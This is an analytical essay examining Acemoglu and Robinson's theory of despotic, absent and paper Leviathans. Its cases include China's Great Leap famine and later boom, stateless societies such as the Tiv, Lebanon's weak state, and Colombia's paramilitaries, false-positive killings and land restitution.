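A quota larger than the entire harvest suggests that the planners either believed the harvest was bigger or did not care how much was left. The Huaidian numbers are not enough to tell which, but the party had made it dangerous to correct a mistaken belief. Anyone who mentioned the famine might be called "a negator of the Great Harvest" and face "struggle", which could mean being beaten to death.

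Some local officials knew about the famine, so a lack of information was not the whole problem in this county. Zhang Fuhong, a party official in the same county, tried to do something about it. On 11 November 1959 his comrades, led by the county party secretary, Ma Longshan, began beating him for "right deviationism", and they continued until he died eight days later.

Ordinary people had even less room to resist. The party had moved cooking and eating into communal kitchens, so cadres could withhold food from anyone who disobeyed. In Huaidian, cadres beat 3,528 people, 636 of whom died.

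The state's capacity made the disaster worse. A weaker state with the same foolish quota would have left much of the harvest in the villages. Abacha's government, for example, could hardly have found, weighed and carried off the grain of 36,000 people.

### Why despotic growth might not last

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that economies can grow under despotic rule, but they think that such growth is "necessarily transitory". They have built up the argument over several works, and it has five premises:

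- A capable state can push labour and money into roads, factories or export crops, and so raise output.
- Growth of this kind comes largely from adopting technology that richer countries already have.
- A country that has caught up can keep growing only by innovating.
- Innovation needs creativity, and creativity needs liberty.
- Rulers who answer to nobody will not protect liberty, or the rule of law, for long.

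The 2016 paper adds that despotic states lack legitimacy, since nobody agreed to them, and that this limits how much people will cooperate even with a ruler who wants growth. None of this comes from the contest model, which does not include invention, so the argument needs separate support.

Few people would dispute that despotic states can produce growth for a time, as the Soviet Union did. The premise about liberty is much shakier. If liberty means freedom from domination for everybody, the United States lacked it in 1930 but was still inventive. The premise is more plausible if liberty means only that engineers and entrepreneurs can try new things and keep the rewards, but a despot can grant that. The argument then depends on the last premise, that he will eventually take this freedom back because nobody can stop him. Any given despot seems quite likely to do so, but it isn't certain,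 and the premise doesn't specify when.

### China since 1978

China's economy has since had what *China's Great Boom as a Historical Process (2020)* calls the largest growth spurt in recorded history. It happened under the same party that had run the Great Leap Forward, and neither voters nor independent courts gained the power to remove its leaders.

Acemoglu and Robinson replied to this objection in their 2012 book *Why Nations Fail*. In a passage titled *The Irresistible Charm of Authoritarian Growth*, they credit Deng Xiaoping's reforms with starting the boom by moving China's economic institutions far from Mao's. Most state-owned firms now had to seek profits and compete abroad. China also had cheap labour and access to foreign markets, capital and technology. On this account, politics stayed despotic while the economy became freer, and the boom was catch-up growth.

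*China's Great Boom as a Historical Process* supports part of the reply. It links the boom to the weakness of central government after the Cultural Revolution, which left room for initiatives from below. Something similar had happened in the treaty ports before 1949. If so, China grew because the state loosened its control over the economy, not because it was despotic. The state did not loosen its political control. Deng expanded the system of re-education through labour, which he considered a useful complement to economic reform, and in 2012 about 160,000 people were still in its camps. Officials could hold them for up to four years without any legal process.

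The reply saves the theory but limits what it can explain. Mao's China and Deng's China were both Despotic Leviathans, yet one had a catastrophic famine and the other had record growth, so the label cannot explain the difference. Economic policy explains most of it, along with whatever made the leadership change that policy.

Acemoglu took the argument further in *China's Economy Is Rotting from the Head*, an October 2022 column. He saw mounting evidence of stagnation and blamed Xi Jinping's tightening control. For example, he described academics who choose research topics to please the deans and department heads with power over their careers, and cited evidence that the quality of research was suffering. He also expected no independent expert or domestic newspaper to speak up about Xi's mistakes. This is a much milder form of the same failure to correct errors that occurred in 1959.

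People curry favour with deans in democracies too, so this is modest evidence. Slower growth would not prove much either, because growth usually slows as countries get richer. The argument would be borne out only if China stopped catching up with rich countries while still well behind them, and if the cause were a shortage of innovation rather than, say, an ageing population. Without a condition like this, a prediction that growth will end one day can never be proved false.

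### Robinson's doubts

Robinson no longer seems satisfied with the answer in *Why Nations Fail*. In his 2024 essay he writes that no existing theory explains how China could grow as it has under what looks like a totalitarian system. He thinks China is probably already innovating at the frontier in at least some key technologies. If he is right, innovation may not need liberty, or may need only the narrow kind that a despot can allow.

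He lists several rival explanations. Some scholars think that China has checks and balances in practice, though they are hard to see. Others think that informal deals and coalitions serve the purpose that formal institutions serve in the West. He himself suggests that there may be more than one cultural route to good government. The Confucian tradition relied on promotion by merit and on individuals, including rulers, improving themselves, whereas Aristotle and his successors relied on a constitution that balanced one group against another.

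The cultural explanation has a problem with timing, because China's famine and its boom were only twenty years apart and followed the same Confucian past. Robinson points to historians who argue that China's system could always have produced growth, but that poor Qing leadership, Western expansion and civil disorder held it back for two centuries. They may be right, but this kind of theory could fit almost any record, because it attributes two hundred bad years to misfortune and only forty good ones to the underlying system.

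His other examples are mixed. South Korea's three largest exports in 1970 were clothing, plywood and wigs made of human hair, and he asks why Rwanda should not develop in a similar way. But South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s, and much of its work at the technological frontier came later, roughly as the original argument would predict. He also mentions Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where much of the wealth comes from oil and gas.

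Robinson's most useful suggestion may be that inventing a modern economy requires different things from joining one that already exists. Britain had no one to copy, but a country that industrialises today can buy machines, send students abroad and sell to rich customers. It may be able to do all this with institutions that would never have produced the first steam engine. This would explain much despotic growth without appealing to Confucian culture. It leaves open how far a despotic state can develop once it has little left to copy, and China will test this.

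### Recognising the type

Growth is a poor guide to whether a state is despotic. It is more useful to ask who can say no to the government, who can report that a policy is failing, and who can remove the leader. The formal answers are often misleading. Rwanda has elections and village meetings, and Zhang Fuhong held a post from which he should have been able to raise the alarm. What happened to people who used such powers is more informative, such as whether a farmer who refused to move kept his land, or whether an official who reported bad news kept his job.

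Even a long record can be misleading when nobody has yet tried to use a power. The Botswana Democratic Party governed Botswana from independence in 1966, and in his 2024 essay Robinson called the country a de facto one-party state. But he argued that its leaders were accountable, because modernised traditional institutions obliged politicians and civil servants to justify themselves to ordinary citizens. Someone who looked only at election winners might have classed Botswana with Rwanda. Later in 2024, voters removed the party from office, and it handed over power.

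## The Absent Leviathan and the cage of norms

Under an Absent Leviathan, no central body can enforce a rule on everyone. Custom settles who is in the wrong, what the wrongdoer owes and who may take revenge. Acemoglu and Robinson (2016) cite an estimate that about a third of West Africans lived without a state when European powers divided up Africa in the late nineteenth century.

A state can disappear without anyone planning it. In 2011 Syrians began protesting against the despotic government of Bashar al-Assad. During the civil war that followed, the state vanished from much of the country, and armed groups such as Islamic State moved in. Acemoglu and Robinson put the deaths at up to 500,000 in a population of about 18 million. But they are more interested in societies that keep the state out on purpose because people fear they could not control it once it existed.

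The contest model in their 2023 article does not include this fear. People who fear what a small state might grow into are looking far ahead, and in the model players that patient end up with an inclusive state, so the argument from fear has to rest on historical evidence.

### How custom keeps order, and at what price

The Akan, who live in what are now Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, had well-developed customs for settling disputes. Joseph-Marie Bonnat, a French trader, described their village hearings in the nineteenth century. The elders sat under the shadiest tree in the early morning, and anyone who was not working came to listen and take sides. Most cases ended amicably. The guilty party usually paid in palm wine, which those present shared, or in a serious case with a sheep and some gold dust. Someone who defied the community could lose the support of kin and neighbours, or face their combined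 force. In the 1850s Brodie Cruickshank, a British administrator, thought merchandise was as safe on the roads there as on the best roads in Europe.

In exchange for this protection, people had to live within the cage of norms. Robert Rattray, a colonial anthropologist who studied the Asante, a large Akan group, in the 1920s, recorded one of their proverbs: "If you have not a master, a beast will catch you." The beast might be a slave trader, since people without powerful relatives were easy to seize and sell. They therefore attached themselves to a kin group and obeyed its elders, which Rattray called "voluntary servitude".

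Pawning shows how far such servitude could go. A pawn was a person handed over as security for a debt or other obligation, and in principle the family could buy the pawn back. Bwanikwa, a girl of the Luba people in central Africa, became one when her father's head wife died. Custom required him to hand over three slaves as compensation for the death. He could find only two, so he gave one of his four daughters as the third. He promised to buy her back but never could, and she remained a slave.

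Another Luba child, Goi, was captured in a raid and marched towards the coast. He was so starved that nobody would give a hen for him. A missionary bought him for a handkerchief worth about fivepence and told him he was free, but Goi did not want to be, because he expected someone to catch and sell him again.

Custom also tends to favour the people who interpret it. Acemoglu and Robinson point to the Pashtunwali, the customary code of the Pashtuns of Afghanistan and Pakistan. It requires generosity to guests and revenge for insults, and it bars most women from leaving home without a male relative. These women's situation closely fits Pettit's account of domination, although no official is involved.

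These cases are good evidence that custom can dominate people, but weaker evidence that the lack of a state was to blame. The Asante had one of the most powerful states in precolonial Africa, and Acemoglu and Robinson have to argue that its customs of servitude came from an earlier, stateless time. The slave trade, in which rulers took part, also created much of the danger that made people seek masters. A visitor to Sierra Leone in 1805 and 1806 described how a king who could not yet pay for goods from a slave ship would leave a wife, sister or child as a pawn.

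### The Tiv and the fear of power

The Tiv, who farm around the Benue River in Nigeria, are a better test because they had no state of their own before British rule. They lived in extended family communities, each called a *tar*, where male elders held what authority there was.

*Tsav* is the Tiv word for power, especially power over other people. The Tiv believed it was a substance that grew on the heart, and that they could find it by opening a dead person's chest. Someone with tsav could make others do what he wanted, or kill them using fetishes. Some people had it naturally, but eating human flesh made it grow. The plural, *mbatsav*, means both powerful people and a group of witches who rob graves to eat the corpses.

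The Tiv suspected every successful man, because they believed his power might have come from cannibalism. The anthropologist Paul Bohannan, who studied the Tiv with his wife Laura from the mid-1940s, wrote that they never fully trusted powerful men, however much they liked them. If a man gained too much power, people accused him of witchcraft and he lost his influence. Laura Bohannan described several chiefs who tried to accumulate power and failed, although her account is a fictionalised memoir.

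Frederick Lugard, who ran the colony for the British, favoured indirect rule, which meant governing through local leaders. The Tiv had no leaders with enough authority to give orders, so after 1914 he created chiefs. These "warrant chiefs" held office by a British warrant and had to keep order, collect taxes and organise labour for roads and railways.

In the summer of 1939 most social and economic activity in Tivland stopped. A man called Kokwa was selling charms to protect people from the mbatsav, and a cult named Nyambua had grown up around his shrine. Each initiate received a leather-covered wand and a fly whisk. The whisk could supposedly smell out tsav that came from cannibalism, and initiates pointed it at the warrant chiefs. An accused chief lost the authority the British had given him.

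Bohannan concluded that Nyambua was a movement against authority in general, not the British in particular. Earlier events give this some support. In *History of the Tiv*, written before the Second World War, the Tiv historian Akiga Sai describes four other movements against tsav, under the names *budeli*, *ijôv*, *ivase* and *haakaa*. But he also describes financial extortion by the chiefs of his day and the ways they acquired wives. Some of the people who pointed whisks in 1939 may have objected strongly to their own chiefs but not to chiefs in general.

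Acemoglu and Robinson quote Sai as a Tiv elder, but he was about forty in 1939 and had lived among missionaries since he was thirteen, which may have coloured his view of witchcraft. In the quoted passage, he says the Tiv acted when too many murders by tsav had spoilt the land. He does not mention any fear that a state might form. That explanation is Acemoglu and Robinson's inference, and in 2016 they called it only "likely". People who believed they were fighting murderers could have prevented a state from forming without meaning to.

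The Tiv did not suppress hierarchy completely either. Acemoglu and Robinson wrote in 2016 that the Tiv had no chiefs before colonial rule, but in their 2019 book they wrote that the Tiv had chiefs with little authority. The later version seems more accurate. Sai distinguishes an older office, the Tor Agbande or drum chief, from what he calls the "Whiteman's chief". *The history of political change among the Tiv* (1994) places an "Age of the Drum Chiefs" before the British conquest.

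### Equality, confinement and the slippery slope

The norms that kept Tiv men roughly equal gave women a much lower status. Sai describes marriage by exchange, in which a family gave one of its women to another family and received a wife for one of its men. He also describes the inheritance of wives and lists things forbidden to women. Men had more freedom, but elders and kin prescribed much of what they did, and there was little room to form associations outside the family.

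Everyone feared witchcraft. The Tiv knew that people died of illness, accidents and old age, but they thought that someone with tsav must also have willed each death. They also believed that the mbatsav could trick a person into eating human flesh and then control him. A prosperous man whose relatives kept dying had reason to fear that his neighbours suspected him of witchcraft.

According to Acemoglu and Robinson, this is also why the Tiv could block a ruler but could not have supervised one. The Athenians could keep ostracism in reserve, so a politician who behaved well had little to fear from it. But because people were always dying, the Tiv never stopped looking for witches to blame, and even a well-behaved leader could not be sure of escaping accusation.

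The Tiv also had no assembly or association that could bring members of different clans together to watch a government, so the first state would probably have meant one clan ruling the others. Once people began to respect a ruler, their belief that his power came from witchcraft would have weakened too. Acemoglu and Robinson call this danger a slippery slope. If they are right, the Tiv could only choose between a despot and no state, and it was sensible to refuse a state.

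The argument is plausible, but nobody has seen what a home-grown Tiv state would have done. In the main rival explanation, the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst attributed the lack of states in much of Africa to low population density, which made a state too costly for what it would bring in. Robinson and Philip Osafo-Kwaako published evidence against this in 2013, but it does not show that fear was the reason in any particular society.

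### Lebanon

Sai found that questions made the Tiv suspicious. Some elders assumed that anyone taking notes would pass them to the tax collectors, who would raise the rates. If a man seemed willing to answer honestly, his relatives might wink or pull faces to stop him. The political scientist James Scott calls a society "legible" when the state knows enough about it to tax, regulate and coerce it. The Tiv preferred to stay illegible, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the Lebanese do too.

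Lebanon held its last census in 1932, under French rule, and it recorded 51 per cent of the population as Christian. When the country became independent in 1943, a National Pact divided power on that basis. The president would always be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. The deputy prime minister and deputy speaker would be Greek Orthodox, and the army's chief of general staff a Druze. Christians would have six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims.

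A new census in Lebanon might show that some communities have more power than their numbers justify, which would put the country's power-sharing bargain at risk. Civil war broke out in 1975 even without one. The Taif agreement of 1989, which ended the war, weakened the president and divided parliament equally between Christians and Muslims without a new count of the population.

Lebanon recognises 18 communities, which do much of what a state would do. They provide health care and electricity, and run their own television stations and football clubs. Each also has its own religious law on marriage and divorce, a modern form of the cage of norms. The Shia movement Hezbollah built a private army alongside the national one, and armed clans operate in the Bekaa Valley.

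In his 2015 Munich lecture, Acemoglu used figures on Lebanon's parliament to illustrate the weakness of the country's central institutions. Its 128 members had met 21 times since their election in June 2009. In 2013 they met twice and passed two laws, one of which extended their own term by 18 months. He said parliament had not voted on a budget for eight years, but he also dated the last one to 2005, ten years before the lecture. In July 2015 the main landfill closed with no replacement, and rubbish piled up in Beirut.

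These figures describe one bad period, and some are out of date. Parliament passed a budget in October 2017, and Lebanon held a parliamentary election in May 2018, nine years after the previous one. Acemoglu's statement that the country had no income tax was wrong even in 2015, since Lebanon had taxed incomes for decades. Lebanon also had a national electricity company, but it was so unreliable that many households paid for private generators.

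Lebanon's state remained weak. The banking system collapsed in 2019, and the government defaulted on its foreign debt in March 2020. From October 2022 the country had no president for more than two years, until parliament elected the army commander, Joseph Aoun, in January 2025. In August 2025 the cabinet told the army to plan how to bring all weapons under state control. The main target was Hezbollah, which had been damaged by a recent war with Israel. Past governments had avoided giving such an order, but it will establish the state's authority only if the army can disarm a group that refuses.

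It is less clear who wants the Lebanese state to be weak. Acemoglu and Robinson think the communities fear that a rival community might capture a stronger state. But they also quote Ghassan Moukheiber, a Christian member of parliament, who said the chamber was empty because the people running the country did not want parliament competing with them. Communal leaders who hand out jobs and services have an interest in a weak state even if their followers would be better off with a stronger one.

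The protests over the rubbish suggest that many followers were dissatisfied. In 2015 a movement called YouStink demanded wider political change and was promptly accused of working for almost every party and several foreign embassies. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves describe a society "divided against itself" and unable to act together. An Absent Leviathan should score high on the power of society, so their description is one reason to ask whether Lebanon is closer to a Paper Leviathan.

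The political scientist Joel Migdal described a similar pattern in *Strong Societies and Weak States* (1988). He argued that in many poor countries landlords, chiefs and local bosses set the rules people live by, and a central government that needs their support cannot impose its own. Such a society is strong enough to resist the state, but its members may have little power over these strongmen. Much of the supposed strength of Lebanese society seems to be of this kind.

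### The case for doing without a state

In a review of *The Narrow Corridor* for the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank in California, the economist Claudia Williamson Kramer thinks that Acemoglu and Robinson dismiss stateless societies too quickly. Her main objection is that they compare statelessness with a Shackled Leviathan. That may well be better than no state, but Acemoglu and Robinson themselves say it is rare. Most societies that gain a state will get a worse one, and anarchy may be better than that. She cites her own work with the economist Peter Leeson, who has argued that people often govern themselves better than outsiders expect.

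Kramer also finds the theory circular. People can shackle a state only if they already have participatory habits and norms that favour liberty, which they must have developed without a state. She asks why people who can do that need a state, and suggests that some stateless societies could be peaceful and prosperous without stifling their members. She says the fear of the cage of norms is "not sufficiently established".

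Athens partly answers the question about circularity. Its citizens had an assembly before Solon, but individual creditors had little reason to free the debtors they held in bondage. The debtors went free only when Solon, who had authority over all the creditors, released them. The habits that help people control a state may not be enough to end private domination.

Kramer's point about the comparison is strong when it comes to violence. Pinker's average of over 500 per 100,000 includes deaths in war, and Acemoglu and Robinson compare it with murder rates today in the United States and Norway, two countries with Shackled Leviathans. In Huaidian, under a despotic state at its worst, beatings by party cadres alone killed about 1,750 people per 100,000 in ten months, more than three times Pinker's average. But Huaidian was one commune during a catastrophe, and most years under most despots are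 much less deadly.

Peace is possible without a state, but it was unusual among the hunter-gatherer societies that the anthropologist Carol Ember studied. She found in 1978 that two thirds of them went to war at least every other year, while a tenth had no warfare.

Customs could lead to killing even where there was no war. Among the Gebusi of New Guinea, almost 700 people per 100,000 died by homicide each year in the 1940s and 1950s, mostly in peaceful times, probably because the Gebusi blamed every death on witchcraft and went looking for the witch. The Tiv had a similar belief, but Acemoglu and Robinson give no murder rate for them, so it is hard to say how many deaths resulted from keeping the Tiv equal.

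Comparing the same place before and after a state arrived would be more informative, and Acemoglu and Robinson attempt this with Wyoming. In 1868 vigilantes in Cheyenne were hanging suspected criminals, and today the murder rate is about 1.9 per 100,000. They have no early figure for Cheyenne, so they borrow rates of 83 from the California gold rush and 100 from Dodge City. The fall is large by either figure. But Wyoming acquired a state whose government its settlers could vote for, which is the rare case that Kramer says should not be the benchmark.

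The evidence on servitude is harder for Kramer to answer. Bwanikwa's father gave her away because custom required it, and nobody in her community had the authority to stop him. Kramer refers to a literature on successful anarchy, but her review does not describe a stateless society that was free of such customs. Still, a state strong enough to free Bwanikwa could also have enslaved her, so whether she would have been better off under one depends on who controlled it.

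The state available to the Tiv in practice was Lugard's colonial administration. Marriage by exchange ended under British rule, which removed one part of the cage, but the British also made the Tiv pay taxes and obey chiefs they had not chosen. Several Tiv groups fought the British army and lost, because norms that could bring down an ambitious neighbour did not work against a foreign force. Accusations of witchcraft could discredit the new chiefs but could not make the colonial administration accountable to the Tiv. Nigerian politicians took over that administration in 1960.

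## The Paper Leviathan

When Nigerian politicians took over the colonial administration in 1960, it had ministries, courts and a police force, but most Nigerians had never agreed to it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that many states in Africa and Latin America began this way, with local politicians inheriting a colonial apparatus that society could not block and had no good way to control. Most of these states became, at best, Paper Leviathans, unable to enforce their laws across much of their territory and answerable to hardly anyone.

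A Paper Leviathan can still be brutal. Its soldiers and police carry guns, and a government that cannot supervise them may be as dangerous to live under as one that orders killings. People also have to deal with whoever holds power where the state does not, such as a guerrilla commander or a landowner with a private army.

The contest model cannot explain why rulers would leave a state this weak for generations. Acemoglu and Robinson look for the reasons in Colombia.

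### A thin state

In the nineteenth century a French ambassador asked the Colombian politician Aníbal Galindo why his country, after eighty years of independence, had not built even a cart road from the highlands around Bogotá to the river port of Honda. The distance was eighteen leagues, or roughly 100 kilometres, and travellers still used the mule track the Spanish had left, which was by then in worse repair. The ambassador added that even the smallest of Colombia's revolutions had cost a hundred times as much as the road would have. *The Misery in Colombia* (Robinson, 2016) quotes the exchange to show how old the problem is.

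Spain had not built much of a state in Colombia. In 1794 Bogotá and the port of Cartagena housed 70 per cent of all crown employees in the colony, according to *State Capacity and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, García-Jimeno and Robinson, 2015). In 1870 Colombia had about one public employee for every 600 inhabitants, while the United States had one for every 90. Colombia's tax revenue was still only around 5 per cent of national income in 1970.

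By the time of Acemoglu and Robinson's 2016 paper, tax revenue had risen to about 14 per cent, roughly the same as in Ghana or Benin. Personal income tax raised only 1 per cent of national income. The government relied so heavily on taxing consumption that the poorest tenth of Colombians paid 4.5 per cent of their income in tax and the richest tenth 2.8 per cent. Colombia had fewer government employees, relative to its labour force, than any other country in Latin America. In some ministries half the staff were "provisional", meaning managers had hired them outside the normal rules, probably often as a political favour.

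National averages hide large differences within Colombia. By a measure that covers schooling, health, work and housing, 14.3 per cent of people in Envigado, next to Medellín, were poor in 2005, compared with everyone in several remote municipalities. Robinson calls the pattern a fractal, because each region has its own prosperous core and poor, violent edge.

### Paramilitaries as a local government

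In 1977 a farmer named Ramón Isaza formed a group of ten men to fight the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), the country's largest guerrilla movement. Landowners and some drug dealers supported him. By 2000 his army controlled about 15,000 square kilometres.

His son-in-law commanded 250 uniformed men in and around the municipality of Sonsón. Their written statutes applied, in principle, to their own members as well as to civilians. They had civilian tax collectors and a separate "social team", and they taxed every landowner and business, including cocaine laboratories. With the money they built hundreds of kilometres of roads, brought electricity to villages, paid teachers and opened a clinic. They also had a radio station, a hymn and a bull ring. All this happened on the main road between Bogotá and Medellín, the country's two largest cities, so the state's absence is hard to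 blame on distance or difficult terrain.

Isaza later told a magistrate that his men had guarded elections in small towns without police and had never told anyone how to vote. A defendant has obvious reasons to say this, and paramilitaries elsewhere certainly cared who won. In 2001, members of the national paramilitary federation and politicians signed a document calling for "refounding" the country. By April 2008, according to figures in Acemoglu's Munich lecture, 62 members of Congress were official suspects in the investigation of links between politicians and paramilitaries, and 33 lawmakers were in jail awaiting trial.

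President Álvaro Uribe negotiated the demobilisation of 34 paramilitary groups in 2006, and around 30,000 people officially laid down their arms. Some may never have been fighters. Investigators found emails on the computer of a commander known as Jorge 40 in which he ordered his men to recruit peasants to pose as paramilitaries at the ceremonies.

### The "false positives"

Uribe had won the presidency in 2002 with a promise to step up the war against the guerrillas. His government offered soldiers bonuses and holidays for killing them, and leaked decrees show that the scheme was running by 2005. Some soldiers murdered civilians, dressed the bodies as guerrillas and reported them as combat deaths. Colombians call these victims "false positives". Acemoglu and Robinson conservatively estimated 1,500 victims and thought there might have been 3,000. In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace,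 a court that the government and the FARC agreed to create in their 2016 peace accord, put the number at no fewer than 6,402 between 2002 and 2008.

Acemoglu and Robinson take the killings as evidence of an undisciplined army and a state without capacity, which seems only partly right. Finding victims, disguising them and filing false reports takes some organisation, and prosecutors described one battalion as a "group of assassins". The army units were capable enough, but the government that paid them for bodies either could not check who the dead were or did not want to know.

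Some accountability has slowly come since. The special court passed its first sentences in September 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Colombia* (2026). It convicted 12 former soldiers over 135 killings and disappearances, and seven former FARC leaders over the kidnapping of at least 21,396 people. All of them received eight years of restricted liberty without prison, the maximum for those who confess. But the court set up no strict monitoring and did not clearly define where they could go, so it is unclear how much the sentences restrict them.

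### Giving back the land

In June 2011 President Juan Manuel Santos signed the Victims Law, his flagship policy. Around 4.8 million Colombians had fled their homes and left behind about 6 million hectares of land, and the law promised to return millions of those hectares within ten years.

The procedure has many steps. According to the Unidad de Restitución de Tierras' *Informe de empalme* (2026), a new agency receives claims for losses since 1991, identifies each plot, gathers evidence and decides whether to enter the land in a register. It then brings the case before specialised judges in the victim's name. After a ruling, it still has to hand over the land, or pay compensation if a return is impossible.

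By June 2013 the agency had received more than 43,500 claims, had started to examine fewer than a fifth of them and had obtained about 450 rulings ordering restitution. Only one family had returned to live on its land as a result. Hundreds of claimants had received threats. The law allowed the state to pay for bodyguards, which Acemoglu and Robinson treat as an admission that the state could not provide ordinary security. They cite a calculation by the Colombian foundation Forjando Futuros that the agency would need 529 years to process its claims, and they projected that 1,300 people would benefit over the law's ten years.

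Both projections were based on the pace of the first few years, which did not last. Congress extended the law to 2031, and by 2025 rulings had benefited more than 12,000 families. According to Human Rights Watch, the courts had decided 41 per cent of the claims that had reached them.

A ruling is still not the same as a farm. The Unidad de Restitución de Tierras' *Contador consolidado reforma rural integral* (2026) gives the position at the end of February 2026:

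| | Hectares covered by rulings | Hectares handed over |
|---|---|---|
| Individual claims | 295,666 | 195,275 |
| Claims by ethnic communities | 813,320 | 462,190 |

About two fifths of the land that judges had awarded had not reached its owners. Individual claimants had received land equal to about 3 per cent of the original 6 million hectares. But more than half of all the land handed over since 2011 was transferred under the government that took office in 2022, so a state that could do almost none of this work in 2013 can now do some of it.

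Powerful opponents may not explain all of the delay. In Sur's *La odisea de la restitución de tierras*, Gerardo Vega, the director of Forjando Futuros, says that nobody contests 73 per cent of cases and that officials could settle those without a judge. If he is right, much of the delay comes from requiring a judge, a safeguard that most cases don't need. But his figure can't show how many cases are free of intimidation, since someone who threatens a claimant at home doesn't need to contest the claim in court.

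### Fear of the centre

Acemoglu and Robinson give two explanations for Colombia's weak state. One is reluctance "from the bottom", the fear that nobody could control a strong central government.

Colombia's regional leaders suspected that one faction, perhaps from the region around Bogotá, would use a national state to dominate the rest. The Rionegro constitution of 1863 therefore dismantled the national army and denied the central government any right to intervene in the states' affairs. Law 20 of 1867 went further, requiring the national government to observe "the strictest neutrality" if citizens of a state rose up to overthrow its government. Colombia had given up by statute the exclusive right to use force, which is part of most definitions of a state.

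The law lasted only until 1880, but armed rebellion remained a fairly minor crime. Under the 1936 penal code, a person who tried to overthrow the government faced six months to four years in prison, and the 1980 code raised this to three to six years. In 1961, when the government proposed a national institute for land reform, one member of Congress warned his colleagues that they were facing "the creation of a leviathan".

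Regions feared losing money as well as freedom. In the 1870s, a plan to spend national funds on a railway that would benefit the east provoked hostility in the west and on the Caribbean coast. As a result, Colombia ended up with small, scattered, badly financed projects, many of which failed.

Acemoglu and Robinson's comparison of all this to the Tiv is strained. The Tiv who pointed whisks at their chiefs were ordinary people, but the Colombians who wrote the 1863 constitution and opposed the institute in 1961 were politicians, many of whom spoke for regional elites. A landowner who votes against land reform may sincerely fear central power, but he also wants to keep his land.

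The evidence about ordinary citizens mainly concerns their norms. Colonial officials answered orders from Spain with the formula "I obey but I do not comply", and Acemoglu and Robinson think a similar antipathy to authority is widespread in Colombian society today. Their example is a radio interview with a lawyer whose firm had helped companies get round a limit on buying land. He said that laws in Colombia were not black or white and had to be interpreted.

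Robinson (2025) has since reinterpreted the same interview in his Nobel lecture, *Paths to the Periphery*, as a case of naked self-interest with no idea of right and wrong behind it. He also describes an experiment he ran with the economists Leopoldo Fergusson and José-Alberto Guerra on the saying *no sea sapo*, "don't be a toad", which Colombians use to silence people who correct bad behaviour. One player divided some money with another, and a third could punish an unfair split. When players could call their punisher a toad, the splits became less fair and the third players punished less. More than half of the recipients expected the insult, yet around 80 per cent of recipients and punishers thought it was wrong to use it and right to punish unfairness.

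If the laboratory finding holds in everyday life, many Colombians tolerate rule-breaking because they expect everyone else to tolerate it, though they would prefer people to follow the rules. Their behaviour is then poor evidence that they want a weak state. Fear of central government explains much of how Colombia's regional politicians behave, but much less of how its citizens do.

### What elites gain from weakness

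The other explanation is that a weak state suits the people who run it, so they are reluctant to strengthen it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this reluctance "from the top" and describe several ways rulers benefit from a weak state.

A politician can buy votes in bulk from a paramilitary commander, which is cheaper than winning over each village. Land is cheaper too. Colombian law limits how much former public land anyone can accumulate, but Robinson reports that in 2010 the sugar company Riopaila-Castilla used 28 shell companies to buy 42,000 hectares in the eastern department of Vichada. Companies belonging to the American firm Cargill bought 53,000 hectares there, at an average of about $800 a hectare. Before 2006, local buyers had paid an average of $24. Robinson thinks the most likely reason for the gap is that armed groups had in effect taken the land from the peasants who held it. Land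 also gains value when fighting recedes and large firms arrive, so the whole gap can't be attributed to theft, but those causes alone would be unlikely to produce a 33-fold increase.

A weak state also keeps the public divided. Where the government provides little, people organise locally, if at all, and ask for local things, such as a bridge or a teacher. Politicians can easily satisfy or deflect such demands. National services would give people in different regions something in common to argue about, and a more united public would be harder to control. Acemoglu cites the Habsburg emperor Francis I, who rejected railways for fear they might bring revolution.

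This fear gives an elite a reason, absent from the contest model, to avoid building state capacity. It also contradicts the model's discouragement effect, because here a more capable state would encourage people to organise.

Rulers outside Colombia seem to have reasoned this way too. Reno (2017) argues that some authoritarian governments in Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia relied on a fragmented society to protect them. When those governments collapsed, the fragments fought one another, so the wars had many sides.

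It is easier to show that elites gained from the state's weakness than that they kept it weak on purpose. Some of what they did suggests otherwise. Uribe expanded the war against the guerrillas and negotiated with the paramilitaries, Santos staked his reputation on the Victims Law, and tax revenue almost tripled as a share of national income after 1970. Robinson accepts that Colombia's institutions have slowly improved. He thinks elites act when disorder threatens them but tolerate it as long as most of it stays in the periphery. This is plausible but hard to test, because the theory can explain any reform as self-protection and any failure to reform as self-interest. Better evidence would be a case where leaders rejected a reform that was popular with voters and would have done them little harm.

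### Why one municipality can do little alone

A state may also stay weak without anyone wanting it to, because local governments depend on their neighbours. Acemoglu and colleagues studied this in Colombia's municipalities. They measured local state capacity by the presence of officials and public offices, such as schools, health posts, notaries, jails and tax offices.

In their model, each municipality decides how much capacity to build while taking account of what its neighbours and the national government do. Its prosperity depends partly on the capacity of the municipalities it borders. The influence of each neighbour has the weight

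1 / [1 + δ₁d(1 + δ₂e)]

where d is the distance between the centres of the two municipalities and e measures how much the altitude varies along the way. The parameters δ₁ and δ₂ set how quickly influence fades with distance and rough terrain. A town across a mountain range therefore matters less than one the same distance down the valley.

A capable local government next door could lead a mayor to build less or more. A mayor has less reason to build a health centre if people can use the one in the next town. But an honest court is easier to run when the surrounding territory isn't lawless, and voters who see a working state next door may demand one for themselves. On balance, the data show that municipalities build more state capacity when their neighbours do.

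Rich places can afford more offices, so a correlation between offices and prosperity would not show which caused which. The study therefore looked for differences in capacity that arose long ago. It used the location of colonial officials and agencies, and the route of the Spanish "royal roads", a network that disappeared after Colombia began building modern roads in the 1930s. A place near a royal road was cheaper for the state to reach, and so tends to have more offices now. The study used neighbours' colonial history in the same way to estimate the effect of neighbours.

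They then calculated what would happen if every municipality with below-median capacity rose to the median:

| Change in the median municipality | Before other municipalities respond | After they respond |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate | down 3 percentage points | down 11 |
| Households with electricity, water and sewerage | up 4 | up 10 |
| Secondary school enrolment | up 3 | up 26 |

A municipality's own capacity accounted for 57 per cent of the initial effect, and spillovers from its neighbours accounted for the other 43 per cent. The later effects are much larger because each improvement prompts others, but they are less certain because they depend on the model being right about how mayors respond.

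The main worry is that colonial roads and officials could have affected today's prosperity through something other than local government. Towns that grew up along a royal road, for example, may have had more trade and better schooling ever since. The results hardly change when the authors control for distance to modern roads and try many alternative specifications, including one that uses only the history of neighbours' neighbours. These checks reduce the worry but can't remove it.

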